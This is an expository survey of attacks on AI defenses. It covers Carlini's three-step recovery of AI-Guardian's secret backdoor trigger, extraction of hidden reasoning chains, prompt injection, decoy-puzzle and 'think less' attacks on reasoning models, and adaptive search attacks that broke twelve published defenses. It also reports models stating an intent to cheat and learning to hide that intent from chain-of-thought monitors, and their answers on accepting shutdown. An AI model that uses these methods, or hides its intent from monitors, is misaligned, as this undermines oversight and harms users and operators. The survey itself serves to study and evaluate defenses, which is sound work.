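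*The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) concedes that hiding a well-built system's design may make it harder to attack, because attackers first have to work out how it functions. But the paper argues that, over decades of experience, secrecy has tended to weaken systems indirectly.

### AI-Guardian's secret trigger

*AI-Guardian* (Zhu, Zhang and Chen, 2023) describes a defense for image classifiers that depended entirely on a secret. The defender deliberately plants a backdoor in the network, a hidden behavior that a particular pattern (the trigger) switches on. The network labels ordinary images normally, but when the trigger covers part of an image, it changes the label according to a secret reshuffling, for example labeling every 7 as "3". To classify an image, the defender adds the trigger, runs the network and reverses the reshuffling. An attacker who computes perturbations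 on the network without the trigger should then fail.

The designers reported that this cut the attack success rate from 97.3% to 3.2%, with a 0.9% loss of accuracy on clean images and almost no extra computation. They listed the need to keep the trigger secure as a limitation, but argued that an attacker would have to hack the server to get it.

Carlini (2023), in *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian*, recovered the secret without breaking into any system. As in the original threat model, he had the network's parameters and could query the defended classifier for its scores. The attack has three steps.

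1. Find which pixels the trigger covers. The attacker starts from a blank image and changes one pixel at a time. If the scores stay the same, the trigger covers that pixel. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, so this takes 785 queries.
2. Find the reshuffling of the labels. The training makes it unusually easy to push an image toward the label that the reshuffling assigns to it. The attacker looks for the easiest wrong label for each class, using only the network's parameters and no queries.
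3. Find the trigger's pattern. The attacker adjusts a candidate pattern until the network with this pattern gives the same scores as the defended classifier. This needs answers for about 78 images, which can come from the first step.

Carlini tested each step on 100 networks with different secrets and recovered the secret perfectly every time. On the model released by AI-Guardian's designers, at a budget of 0.25 on MNIST, his attack produced his chosen label 92% of the time and reduced accuracy to 0%. He describes this as a fall in robustness from the claimed 98% to 8%. The 8% is apparently the share of attempts that missed the chosen label. GPT-4 wrote all the attack code from his instructions, and the designers acknowledged that the attack works.

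AI-Guardian fails both of Carlini and colleagues' tests. An attacker can recover the secret with a few hundred queries, and replacing it means retraining the network, after which the attacker can run the same queries again. In the original evaluation, attack success was also below 30% even at a budget of 2.0, twice the full range of a pixel, which is a familiar warning sign.

*Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) comes closer to Kerckhoffs' principle, since its algorithm is public and only a key is secret. But it assumes that attackers can't see any output computed with the correct key. Anyone who can use a public classifier sees such outputs, and outputs of this kind revealed AI-Guardian's trigger.

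### Judging the chain instead of the answer

Wu and Xiang found that open models resisted prompt injection and passcode theft better with longer reasoning when only the final answer counted. When they instead checked whether the reasoning itself contained the text the attacker wanted, robustness fell as the reasoning grew from 100 to 16,000 tokens.

| Attack | Change in robustness, judged on the chain | What a visible chain gives the attacker |
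|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | From about 90% to below 20% (R1-Qwen-14B) | Little, if only the final output matters |
| Passcode extraction | Down by roughly 60% (R1-Qwen-14B) | The passcode |
| Harmful requests | Down by 20% to 40% (reasoning models in general) | Possibly the harmful instructions |

They call this pattern an inverse scaling law. It matters for openly available models because anyone who runs one can read its reasoning. Wu and Xiang also point to xAI's Grok as a commercial service that showed its reasoning in 2025.

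They support the result with a short argument about probability. Suppose that every token of the chain has a probability of at least $p$ of being harmful, whatever came before it. The chance that a chain of $L$ tokens contains at least one harmful token is then at least

$$1-(1-p)^L.$$

With $p=0.0001$, or one harmful token in ten thousand, the chance is about 1% after 100 tokens, 9.5% after 1,000 and 80% after 16,000.

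### What the bound assumes

Part of this argument has to be true, because a chain of 16,000 tokens includes its own first 100 tokens, and anything harmful in those is also in the full chain. If an evaluator counts every chain in which a forbidden text appears, longer chains can do better only through chance variation between runs. The same would be true of any text, including a long final answer. The passcode result was therefore bound to be a drop, and only the size of the drop is informative. For harmful requests the drop was less certain in advance, because an automated judge decided whether the text as a whole complied.

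The constant minimum $p$ is a stronger assumption. A language model gives almost every token some tiny probability, but if that probability is one in a trillion, the bound is still practically zero after 16,000 tokens. The risk may also change as the model reasons. If the model's reasoning identifies an injected command after 500 tokens and rejects it, there may be almost no further risk, and the total risk would level off.

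The measurements suggest that the risk is uneven. If R1-Qwen-14B is 90% robust after 100 tokens, its average risk over those tokens is about 0.001 per token. At that constant rate, robustness would fall to 35% after 1,000 tokens and to practically zero after 16,000. Robustness of 20% at 16,000 tokens implies a constant rate of only 0.0001, which would give 99% robustness after 100 tokens instead of 90%. Even if robustness at 16,000 tokens were 1%, the same calculation would give 97% after 100. The risk per token must therefore have been much higher at the start, or some prompts must be much riskier than others.

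This doesn't contradict the bound, which gives only a minimum, but it makes the formula unsuitable for predicting robustness at one length from a measurement at another. The preprint's description of the law as "intuitively motivated" fits better than "theoretically motivated", which replaced it in the conference abstract by Wu and Xiang.

The scoring also counts text that may do no harm. In the injection example about what books are made of, a model might write in its reasoning that the answer would be paper but that it was instructed to ignore such questions. The check would probably count this as a failure, even though the model resisted the attack. Wu and Xiang acknowledge that the drop matters less for prompt injection, where attackers usually care only about the final output.

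The same kind of reasoning is a failure when the model is guarding a passcode. If the model repeats the passcode in its chain while reminding itself not to reveal it, anyone who can read the chain learns the passcode. Harmful requests are similar, because the model may work through dangerous instructions in its chain before deciding to refuse.

A visible chain could also help attackers in a way that Wu and Xiang didn't measure, because their attacks were fixed. An attacker who can read the chain can see why an attempt failed and revise it. This could weaken even the final answers, and would make a visible chain more dangerous for prompt injection than we would expect from their figures.

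### Tools that act during reasoning

Hiding the chain of thought doesn't help if the model can act before finishing it. Many current models search the web, run code or call other software while they reason, and these actions take effect even if no one can read the reasoning.

Wu and Xiang simulated this with open models that had no built-in tools by telling them in the prompt that they could call software from within their reasoning. They counted how often injected instructions led to an unsafe call. Phi-4-reason's robustness fell from 100% with a reasoning budget of 100 tokens to about 87% with 8,000.

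This test fits the probability argument better than the earlier injection test, because a single unsafe call may be enough to do damage. But the tools were simulated, and Wu and Xiang present the experiment as a proof of concept. A 100-token budget also leaves a model little room to call any tool, so part of the drop may only reflect that longer chains contain more calls. In a real product, a developer can check each call before it runs, which reduces the risk without hiding or shortening the chain.

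### How hidden chains leak

Attackers have repeatedly obtained reasoning that providers meant to hide. Wu and Xiang cite a 2025 contest, run by the security company Gray Swan, to make o1-preview and o1-mini reveal their reasoning. Both models did so at least ten times in fewer than 8,000 attempts. Most of the successful attacks involved people, and Wu and Xiang expected automated attacks to do better.

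A larger leak followed in 2026, when Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues recovered hidden chains from models by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google (*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*). To avoid storing the chains, the companies sent them in encrypted form to customers' software, and a weakness in this arrangement made the text recoverable. On 120 programming problems, the length of the recovered text usually matched the number of reasoning tokens the provider reported, but nobody outside the companies can confirm every word without the originals.

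The leak also affected people who had no part in the attack. Developers often publish logs of their sessions with AI agents, including encrypted chains that they can't read themselves. From 315,320 such chains, Panfilov and colleagues recovered 367 pieces of personal information and 182 credentials, such as passwords and access keys. In another test, Claude Opus 4.8 gave a harmless final answer about preventing car theft, while its chain contained information that could help a thief. Wu and Xiang warned about this kind of leak for harmful requests, and here it occurred in a commercial model with a hidden chain.

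The attack stopped working after Panfilov and colleagues reported it to the companies. They argue that a deeper limit remains because the model has to read its earlier reasoning to continue from it. They write that encrypted reasoning can never be more than "semi-hidden" unless the model resists every attempt to make it repeat this text. Encryption with a secret key satisfies Kerckhoffs' principle for the stored text, but it doesn't stop the model from repeating it.

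Reasoning across tool calls is a particular weak point. *EchoCoT* (Qu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence from five commercial models that reasoning chains can be recovered if they stay available to the model between tool calls.

Access to the reasoning also differs between products. *RECAST* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tried three published extraction methods on Claude Sonnet 5.5 through a standard chat interface, and none recovered any reasoning. The test used only one or two questions and shows that these methods don't work there as published, but an attacker who adapted them might still succeed.

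*RECAST* instead has another model write a plausible chain of reasoning from the question and the final answer. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) distinguishes such reconstruction from exposing the hidden chain itself. A reconstruction may be useful for training a competing model, but it can't leak a passcode that appeared only in the real chain.

### Why providers hide the chain

When OpenAI released its first o1 models in 2024, it explained why it hid their chain of thought from users. It cited user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the chain, as the developer Simon Willison quotes in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*. OpenAI also didn't want to show users an "unaligned" chain, meaning one it hadn't trained to follow its content rules.

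In March 2025, OpenAI reported that its models often state in their chains that they intend to cheat on a task, and that a second language model can flag this. But directly penalizing such statements in training can teach models to hide their intent and keep misbehaving, which is a reason to leave the chain untrained. A chain that is useful for monitoring may therefore contain text unfit for users.

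OpenAI has kept this position. Its *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes monitoring the chain of thought as potentially far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. Its *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* treats monitoring as one layer of defense alongside safety training, behavioral testing and code review.

This creates a conflict for anyone who wants longer reasoning to be safe even when the chain is visible. A developer could train a model never to write passcodes or dangerous instructions in its chain, which would reduce the leaks that Wu and Xiang measured. But such training is close to the direct supervision that OpenAI warns against, and it might make the chain a less accurate record of the model's reasoning.

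Companies also hide reasoning to protect a competitive advantage, which has nothing to do with robustness. A rival can train its own model on another company's chains, a practice called distillation. Hiding the chains makes this harder but doesn't prevent it. Panfilov and colleagues cite a study that reconstructed chains for GPT-5.4 mini from its answers and reasoning summaries. Training a small open model on these reconstructions raised its score on a mathematics test to 76.0%, compared with 68.4% after training on the answers alone.

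Critics object mainly to the loss of transparency. As a developer who builds on these models, Willison was unhappy with the decision. Panfilov and colleagues point out that users can't remove private data from text they can't read. In the real user sessions they examined, 64 of the 704 sensitive items in the chains appeared nowhere in the visible conversation.

The summaries that some providers show in place of the full reasoning can also mislead users about how a model reached its answer. For one competition problem, the summary of Claude Opus 4.8's reasoning described a step-by-step solution, while the recovered reasoning began by recalling the problem and its answer.

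Panfilov and colleagues see a benefit in letting a model consider harmful information without passing it on, and they don't conclude that every chain should be public. They suggest that providers could stop encrypting the chains of older models so that more people can check them. Providers could also store the chains on their own servers or delete them after each answer. Deleting a chain prevents later theft, but the model then can't build on that reasoning in its next answer.

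Developers who use these models can rely less on secrecy without waiting for the providers. They can keep passwords out of the prompt so that they can't appear in the chain of thought, and they can have the software around the model require approval for risky actions, whatever the model has written while reasoning.

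## Can an attacker control how long the model thinks?

An attacker who can't read a model's reasoning can still influence its length. A purifier such as DiffPure runs the same number of steps for every image, but a reasoning model writes more when a question looks harder. Anyone who supplies part of the model's input therefore has some control over the computation that is meant to protect it. The possible harms affect different people and call for different remedies.

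- Lower safety: the model reasons too little, or about the wrong things, and gives the answer the attacker wants.
- Higher cost: the answer is still correct, but whoever runs the model pays for more computation.
- Denial of service: the extra work delays other people's requests, or uses up the model's token limit before it answers.

### Image classifiers that stop early

A multi-exit network has small extra classifiers, called exits, along its layers. If an exit is confident enough, the network returns that exit's label and skips the remaining layers, which saves computation on easy images.

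*A Panda?* (Hong, Kaya and colleagues, 2020) measured these savings with a score called efficacy, which is close to 1 if most images leave the network early and 0 if every image goes through the whole network. Three of the paper's networks scored between 0.77 and 0.89 on CIFAR-10.

Ordinary attacks didn't slow these networks much. PGD often made an exit confidently wrong, and a confident exit stops the computation whether or not its label is right. Some versions of PGD even raised efficacy. Hong and colleagues therefore changed the attacker's goal from a wrong answer to an uncertain one. Their attack looks for a perturbation $\delta$ that minimizes

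$$\sum_{i=1}^{K-1} L\big(F_i(x+\delta),\,u\big),$$

where $F_i$ is the $i$-th of $K$ exits and $u$ gives every class the same probability. With ten classes, a successful attack leaves each exit about 10% sure of every label, so no exit stops the computation. At a budget of 0.03 (about 8/255), efficacy fell to between 0.01 and 0.06, and accuracy fell from 85–88% to 12–17%.

The attacker can also leave most labels unchanged. One variant kept 81% accuracy with an efficacy of 0.02, so users would notice little, but the operator would lose nearly all the compute savings.

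Hong and colleagues also simulated a small device that runs the network up to its first exit and sends an image to a server only if the prediction there has low confidence. On CIFAR-10, the attack raised the share of images sent from 5% to 96% and the average network delay from 0.5 to about 11 milliseconds, roughly a 22-fold increase. They summarize their results as an amplification of 1.5 to 5 times, which apparently compares the added delay with the 2 milliseconds the attacker spends on each image.

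Adversarial training only partly helped. It raised one network's efficacy under attack from 0.01 to about 0.32, but lowered its efficacy on clean images from 0.77 to between 0.53 and 0.61. Training on the slowdown examples preserved more of the savings, but made the network lose its robustness to ordinary PGD.

### Sponge examples

Even a network without early exits can use more energy on some inputs than on others. Many accelerator chips skip multiplications by zero, so an image that produces fewer zero activations takes more energy to process. Language models also take longer to write longer outputs.

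Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Sponge Examples*, searched for inputs that maximize energy use or delay. The abstract reports 10 to 200 times the normal energy use on vision and language models. According to *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026), the increase was roughly 30-fold for language models under white-box access, and a single input raised a commercial translation service's response time from about a millisecond to several seconds. *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks* (2024) describes a version that doesn't need the model's parameters. It evolves a pool of random images and keeps those that take the most energy or time.

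An attacker can also act during training. Cinà, Demontis and colleagues (2022) showed in *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* that someone who controls a few of the training updates can make a network use more energy on every input, almost cancelling the benefit of the hardware accelerator. They found that repairing such a network may be too expensive for most users. Shumailov and colleagues suggest planning hardware around the input that uses the most energy instead of the average one.

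### Making a reasoning model think less

The simplest attack on a defense that relies on long reasoning is to shorten the reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues call this "think less". Their human attackers found a prompt that made OpenAI's models reason less. The researchers added it to a many-shot attack with 64 invented examples, which were enough to fool the models when they used little computation.

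Adding the prompt made the attack more successful than using the examples alone. The prompt cut computation much more on o1-mini than on o1-preview, and o1-mini was also more vulnerable. Zaremba and colleagues tried only one such prompt in this test and acknowledge that others might fool o1-preview.

An attack that shortens reasoning weakens the claim that longer reasoning protects a model, because a user may request high effort and not get it. Zaremba and colleagues checked whether their other attacks had worked this way. In most cases the amount of computation hardly changed, and in some, such as the attack using capped soft tokens, it increased.

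The perturbed images that made a version of LLaVA skip its explanation work in the same way.

### Nerd sniping

Attacks can also be more likely to succeed when the model reasons for an unusually long time. Zaremba and colleagues compared the 5% of attacked runs that used the most computation with the median run at each level of requested effort. Attacks succeeded more often in the longest runs at every level except the lowest. The researchers call this "nerd sniping", a term for distracting a clever person with an irresistible puzzle, and believe that the model gets stuck in unproductive loops.

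More reasoning can still help on average, because the longest 5% of runs have little effect on the average. The comparison also doesn't show that the extra reasoning caused the failures. A confusing attack might both lengthen the reasoning and succeed more often, just as students spend longer on hard exam questions and still get more of them wrong.

Some evidence suggests that an attacker can use this deliberately. Zaremba and colleagues' automated attacker sometimes found what they call a distraction attack, in which instructions lead the model to spend its computation on tasks unrelated to the rules it should follow.

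### Tasks on which longer reasoning hurts

Longer reasoning can lower accuracy even without an attack. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele et al., 2025) includes tasks built to find such cases. In one, the model reads that it has an apple and an orange, followed by a riddle giving a 61% probability that they are particular varieties. It must then say how many fruits it has, and the correct answer is 2.

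They varied the length of the reasoning in a controlled test by requesting different budgets. In a natural test, they collected five answers to each question and ranked them by length. Both tests compare answers to the same questions, so differences in difficulty can't explain the result, though they might for nerd sniping. In the natural test, however, a run may be long because the model was already confused.

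| Model | Requested budgets | Natural variation in length |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Falls from nearly 100% to about 85–90% | Similar fall |
| DeepSeek R1 | No comparable fall | Falls from 70% to 30% with five distractions |
| OpenAI o3 | Stable | Slight fall |

The evidence that length itself causes errors is therefore strongest for Claude Opus 4. Its reasoning often included the simple answer and then returned to the irrelevant numbers. When the distractions were Python code, its accuracy fell to about 80% with long reasoning. By contrast, o3 improved with more reasoning in the controlled test.

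Several models had a similar problem when asked to predict students' grades. As they reasoned longer, they gave less weight to hours of study, the best predictor, and more to sleep and stress. Giving them a few examples of students with known grades largely corrected this.

The same models kept their high accuracy on standard arithmetic benchmarks, so these results don't suggest that longer reasoning usually hurts. But an attacker who adds text to a web page can choose the distractions, which don't need to resemble a typical question.

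Gema and colleagues also asked models whether they would accept being switched off. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted in 60% of its answers without reasoning and 47% with long reasoning, while o3's rate rose from 72% to 76%. Gema and colleagues conclude that developers should test safety at many reasoning lengths. However, these are answers to a questionnaire, and most of the other safety questions gave flat or noisy results.

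### Decoy puzzles and higher costs

An attacker may want to make a model's answer more expensive without making it wrong. In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) placed a decoy puzzle in material, such as a web page, that a model reads to answer someone else's question. The model works through the puzzle in its hidden reasoning and then answers the user normally. Many applications charge users a fixed price or nothing, so the operator pays for the extra tokens.

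To make a model think longer, an attacker's puzzle needs to be laborious more than difficult. Across three models, Sudoku puzzles took an average of 21,080 reasoning tokens, compared with 8,923 for problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Kumar and colleagues suggest that models explore longest when they can check each small step and go back.

They tested nine models on three datasets. The table gives the average number of reasoning tokens for five of the models on two of the datasets, with and without the decoy.

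| Model | FreshQA | SQuAD | Accuracy on FreshQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 570 → 7,150 (13×) | 160 → 7,440 (46×) | 91% → 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 450 → 5,820 (13×) | 160 → 6,120 (39×) | 76% → 72% |
| GPT-5 | 560 → 3,610 (6×) | 150 → 2,940 (20×) | 84% → 80% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 550 → 3,190 (6×) | 220 → 4,450 (20×) | 89% → 87% |
| Claude 3.7 | 340 → 1,710 (5×) | 140 → 2,870 (20×) | 78% → 83% |

The often-quoted factor of 46 depends as much on the question as on the attack. The decoy added about 7,000 tokens to o1's reasoning on each of the two datasets in the table, but the ratio is much larger on SQuAD because its questions normally need so few tokens. At the $10 per million tokens that Kumar and colleagues give for GPT-5, the cost of reasoning for one FreshQA question rises from about 0.6 cents to 3.6 cents.

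Their later tests included coding agents, which write and run software. The largest increase in reasoning tokens was 12.7-fold (the abstract gives 17-fold), for the agent OpenCode with the model Kimi K2.6. The largest increases for Codex and Claude Code were 4.3-fold and 2.8-fold. All the resulting programs passed their tests, so checking the output wouldn't have exposed the attack. Decoys hidden in images increased reasoning 1.5- to 2.7-fold.

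Newer models weren't more resistant. On FreshQA, o3-mini and GPT-5 both used about 560 reasoning tokens without an attack, but with the decoy, o3-mini used 2,180 and GPT-5 used 3,610. Under attack, Anthropic's Fable 5, released in June 2026, used 2.3 times as many reasoning tokens as Claude 3.7.

An attacker who can send requests directly doesn't need to hide the puzzle. The prompts in *ReasoningBomb* (2026) produced 17,096 to 18,759 tokens on average across ten models, or 6.3 to 6.9 times as many as two sets of ordinary questions. But a set of competition mathematics problems produced 12,338 reasoning tokens, so anyone can get much of this effect with legitimate questions.

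Comparisons between these attacks are unreliable. When Kumar and colleagues tried ReasoningBomb on o1, it increased reasoning by a factor of only 1.12, compared with 14.6 for their own method, while *ReasoningBomb* reports that its method beat the alternatives. The two teams designed their attacks for different situations. Kumar and colleagues assume an attacker who controls only a document and needs the user's answer to stay correct.

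Researchers have found other ways to lengthen reasoning. *Inducing Overthink* (2026) searches for ambiguous or logically inconsistent inputs, and *CODE* (2026) adds contradictions to documents that a system retrieves. The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) also lists hidden triggers planted during training and perturbations that keep a model from finishing.

Longer reasoning can cause denial of service when users share the same hardware. Suppose a server can generate a million reasoning tokens a minute. At o1's normal 570 tokens per FreshQA question, it answers about 1,750 questions a minute. If one question in ten contains a decoy, the average rises to 1,228 tokens and the server answers only about 810. Kumar and colleagues describe this risk, but they measure tokens, not the delay for other users.

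### Minimum budgets, caps and monitoring

The obvious reply to a "think less" prompt is a minimum budget of reasoning tokens, which Wu and Xiang enforced in their tests on open models. To measure how well such limits work, *s1* (2025) uses the share of runs whose length $a$ stays within them:

$$\text{Control}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\mathbb{I}\big(a_{\min}\le a\le a_{\max}\big).$$

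Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of runs, and $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The experiments in *s1* usually set only the maximum. Asking for more reasoning is less dependable, and Gema and colleagues found only a modest correlation between the budget they requested and the length of the reasoning they got.

Zaremba and colleagues didn't report testing a minimum reasoning budget against their "think less" prompt. A minimum would make skipping the reasoning harder, but an attacker could still fill the required length with irrelevant work. GPT-5 normally uses 150 reasoning tokens on a SQuAD question, so a minimum of 3,000 would also raise the cost of every such question by as much as the decoy does.

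A token cap limits the cost of each request, but one low enough to stop decoys would also cut off difficult legitimate questions. With a cap of 4,000 tokens, o1 could still use seven times its normal number of tokens on a FreshQA question, while a competition problem that needs 12,000 would go unfinished. Kumar and colleagues warn that users who reach a limit may pay for an incomplete or empty answer. In that case, the cap saves the operator money but helps the attacker deny service.

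As a possible defense, Kumar and colleagues propose a cap on thinking that varies with the question, but they haven't tested it. The system would estimate the effort needed from the user's own words, which the attacker can't change. It would ignore the retrieved text, because an attacker could use that text to select a higher effort level.

An operator can monitor for runs that are unusually short or unusually long. Zaremba and colleagues suggest flagging runs with unusually little computation, and note that distraction attacks can use an abnormally large amount. Hong and colleagues suggest flagging users whose images pass the early exits too often. Neither team measured how many harmless requests such a monitor would flag. Suppose one request in a thousand is an attack, and every attack is among the longest 5% of runs. A monitor that flags that 5% would flag about 50 harmless requests for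 each attack.

An attacker can also keep the length of the reasoning within the normal range, as attackers did with the values checked by detectors of adversarial images. GPT-5's 3,610 tokens under attack would look ordinary for a difficult question, and *ReasoningBomb* measured an average of 4,268 on one of its sets of harmless questions. A monitor would have to compare the length with what each question normally needs.

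A defender can also screen or clean the text before the model reads it. In Kumar and colleagues' tests, three commercial or open prompt-injection detectors caught none of the decoys. The researchers also used GPT-4o to remove irrelevant text and, separately, to paraphrase everything. Without a defense, a general-purpose decoy raised reasoning sixfold, and paraphrasing brought it down to half the normal amount. A decoy written to fit the surrounding document still raised reasoning 1.5-fold after paraphrasing. Removing irrelevant text stopped this decoy but not the general-purpose one.

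Accuracy was 60% without an attack, 40% to 50% after paraphrasing, and 30% or less after filtering. Kumar and colleagues call the defenses they tested largely ineffective, but paraphrasing removed most of the extra thinking the attack caused. The effect of paraphrasing on accuracy is uncertain because every accuracy in this test is a multiple of ten percentage points, which suggests very few questions, and because the undefended model scored 100% under attack.

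Kumar and colleagues also propose, but do not test, monitoring the model's reasoning, where work on an unrelated puzzle would be easy to spot. They caution that models under pressure may write more cryptic reasoning, which would make monitoring less reliable.

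## Which lessons from vision apply to testing a reasoning defense?

Croce and colleagues end their study of nine iterative defenses with six recommendations for evaluators, nearly all of which apply to a model that reasons before it answers. Zaremba and colleagues open their o1 study by quoting Nicholas Carlini, who said of adversarial machine learning in a 2024 talk that "we wrote over 9,000 papers in ten years and got nowhere", but those years did teach researchers how to test a defense.

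### Five tests

The table adapts the recommendations to a reasoning model and compares the o1 study with them. The third test combines the recommendation on exact gradients with the one on approximate gradients.

| Test for an image defense | Equivalent for a reasoning model | o1 study |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer perturbations from the base model, including near misses | Find attacks at the lowest reasoning effort and reuse them at the highest | Partly done |
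| Search with black-box attacks | Revise attacks by trial and error at every effort level | Done, with up to 25 attempts |
| Run white-box attacks on the full defense and try several backward passes | Optimize the input through the reasoning chain | Partly done, with one approximation |
| Average over the defense's randomness | Draw new chains while optimizing the attack | Not done |
| Design an attack for this defense | Target the length or direction of the reasoning | Partly done |

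For the transfer test, an evaluator can remove a purifier and attack the bare classifier. A reasoning model has no separate part to remove, so its lowest effort setting is the nearest substitute. Zaremba and colleagues came close to this test with human attackers, trying every successful prompt on the other four settings. At the highest setting, 19% of the reused prompts worked, compared with about 4% of new attempts. An attacker can therefore gain a lot by collecting prompts at easier settings first. However, the 19% combines prompts from all four lower settings and leaves out near misses, which for a language model could be prompts that work once in 50 tries at low effort.

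Of these tests, the o1 study covers the black-box test best. An automated attacker was run against the model at every effort level, and longer reasoning helped when the rules were clear. The main weakness is that the attacker was limited to 25 attempts.

Averaging matters because a model writes a different chain of thought each time, so each prompt has a success rate. If a prompt works 20% of the time, an attacker who tries it once will discard it 80% of the time, but ten tries will produce at least one success 89% of the time. Zaremba and colleagues took several samples per prompt to measure success, but they don't describe resampling chains of thought during the search for an attack.

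Croce and colleagues also suggest fixing the random seed to see how much of the protection comes from randomness. When they did this with the contrastive purifier, its robust accuracy fell only from 58.4% to 56.4%. OpenAI could run a similar check by making a model always choose its most probable next token.

An attack designed for the defense should also do better than one that ignores it. The original evaluations of AID-purifier and the contrastive purifier found the opposite, which suggests that their adaptive attacks were faulty. In the o1 study, many-shot examples combined with the "think less" prompt did work better than the examples alone. But the study used only one such prompt, which people had found by hand. An evaluator could search automatically for text that makes the model both reason briefly and answer wrongly, much as PGD made a version of LLaVA skip its explanation.

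### Chains collected in advance

The soft-token attack is the only one in the o1 study that uses gradients of the o1 models themselves. The attacker wants soft tokens $s$ that make a wrong answer $\tilde y$ likely for a problem $x$. The model could reach that answer through many different reasoning chains $z$, so its probability is a sum over all of them:

$$P(\tilde y\mid x,s)=\sum_z p(z\mid x,s)\;p(\tilde y\mid x,s,z).$$

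Nobody can add up every possible chain, but the gradient of the logarithm has a simple form:

$$\nabla_s\log P(\tilde y\mid x,s)=\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\nabla_s\log p(z\mid x,s)+\nabla_s\log p(\tilde y\mid x,s,z)\big].$$

The average covers chains that the model writes with the current soft tokens in the prompt and that end in the wrong answer. But Zaremba and colleagues averaged the same two terms over chains they had collected before optimization began.

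If the model wrote those chains without an attack in the prompt, as the description suggests, most of them contain correct reasoning. The first term then favors soft tokens that leave the reasoning unchanged, and the second favors tokens that make the model answer 42 after correctly calculating 3,498. The attack therefore tries to change the final answer without changing the reasoning. Tokens that mislead the model while it reasons might work better against long chains, but the attack doesn't search for them.

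A closer approximation would draw new chains every few steps and weight each one by the probability that it leads to the wrong answer. Suppose four chains have probabilities of 0.30, 0.05, 0.04 and 0.01. The attack succeeds 10% of the time on average, and the first chain gets 75% of the weight, so the next step mostly makes chains like that one more common. If the wrong answer is very unlikely after every chain, the weights are of little use. The attacker could then start at low effort and raise it gradually, as Yin and colleagues did by training their attacker on weaker models first.

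The success rates in the o1 study are still valid, because Zaremba and colleagues measured them on new problems with newly written chains. A poor gradient can only lead the study to underestimate how strong the attack could be.

Some newer models reason in a few continuous vectors instead of text, so an attacker can compute an exact gradient through the reasoning. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models*, tested eight models on six benchmarks and found that latent reasoning models were generally less robust than models that write out their reasoning, particularly under white-box attacks. Written reasoning may appear more robust partly because gradients are hard to compute through text. But compressing the reasoning into a few vectors could also reduce robustness, and the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

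### Twelve defenses for language models

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked twelve published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection in language models, much as earlier studies had attacked defenses for image classifiers. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses, although the designers of most had reported success rates near zero.

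All the attacks follow the same loop:

1. propose one or more candidate texts;
2. score each by how close the system's response comes to the attacker's goal;
3. select the most promising candidates;
4. update the method of proposing texts, and start again.

Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attack, which differ mainly in who or what proposes the next text.

- Gradient attacks use the model's gradients to choose which tokens to replace.
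- Reinforcement learning trains an attacker model with rewards. The attacker also received the methods section of the paper describing the defense.
- Search attacks keep a pool of candidates and ask a language model to improve them, with up to 800 queries per scenario.
- People write and revise attacks by hand. More than 500 took part in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

None of the twelve defenses relies on longer reasoning. Three add instructions to the prompt, three train the model on known attacks, four put a separate filter around the model, and two use a secret test. Some do use extra computation at inference. MELON, for example, runs an AI agent a second time with a harmless substitute for the user's request, and flags an injection if the agent still tries the same actions. On one model, the search attack succeeded against MELON 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing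 about the defense, and 95% of the time when the attacker knew how it worked.

The next table compares a fixed attack with the search attack on AgentDojo, a test environment where AI agents handle tasks such as email and travel booking. Spotlighting marks parts of the prompt so the model can distinguish trusted from untrusted text. MetaSecAlign is a version of Llama 3.3 trained to ignore injected instructions.

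| Defense | Model | Fixed attack | Search attack | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| None | GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| Spotlighting | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Spotlighting | GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 47% | 73.5 |
| MetaSecAlign | Llama 3.3 70B | 5% | 96% | 37 |
| MELON | GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 71% | 110 |

MetaSecAlign's designers had reported an attack success rate of 2%, which the search attack raised to 96%. Spotlighting hardly helped Gemini 2.5 Pro, even against the fixed attack. It helped more on GPT-5 Mini, a reasoning model, where it lowered the search attack's success rate from 75% to 47%. GPT-5 Mini was the hardest of the models to break, but Nasr and colleagues believe that more attempts would bring high success rates against it too.

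The median query counts show why a limit of 25 attempts is a weakness. With GPT-5 Mini, the median was at least 38 in all eight configurations that Nasr and colleagues tested, so an evaluator who stopped after 25 queries would have missed at least half of the successes. The o1 study used a different attacker and different tasks, so the same may not be true there.

The competition also included models with and without a thinking budget of 16,000 tokens. With no added defense, the share of submissions that succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash was higher with thinking in three of five challenges and lower in the other two. Thinking raised the success rate from 2.9% to 12.8% in one challenge and lowered it from 28.8% to 10.7% in another. This isn't a controlled comparison, because each challenge used a single pair of tasks and the participants differed in skill and effort. The participants could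 also watch the agent's reasoning as it worked, which users of many commercial systems can't do.

### Counting attempts

The success rate of a single attempt understates the risk when an attacker can try again. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^n$. If longer reasoning halved $p$ from 2% to 1%, the chance of a break within 100 attempts would fall from about 87% to 63%, but the attacker could undo the improvement by making twice as many attempts. A moderate gain from reasoning therefore protects mainly systems that limit or detect repeated attempts.

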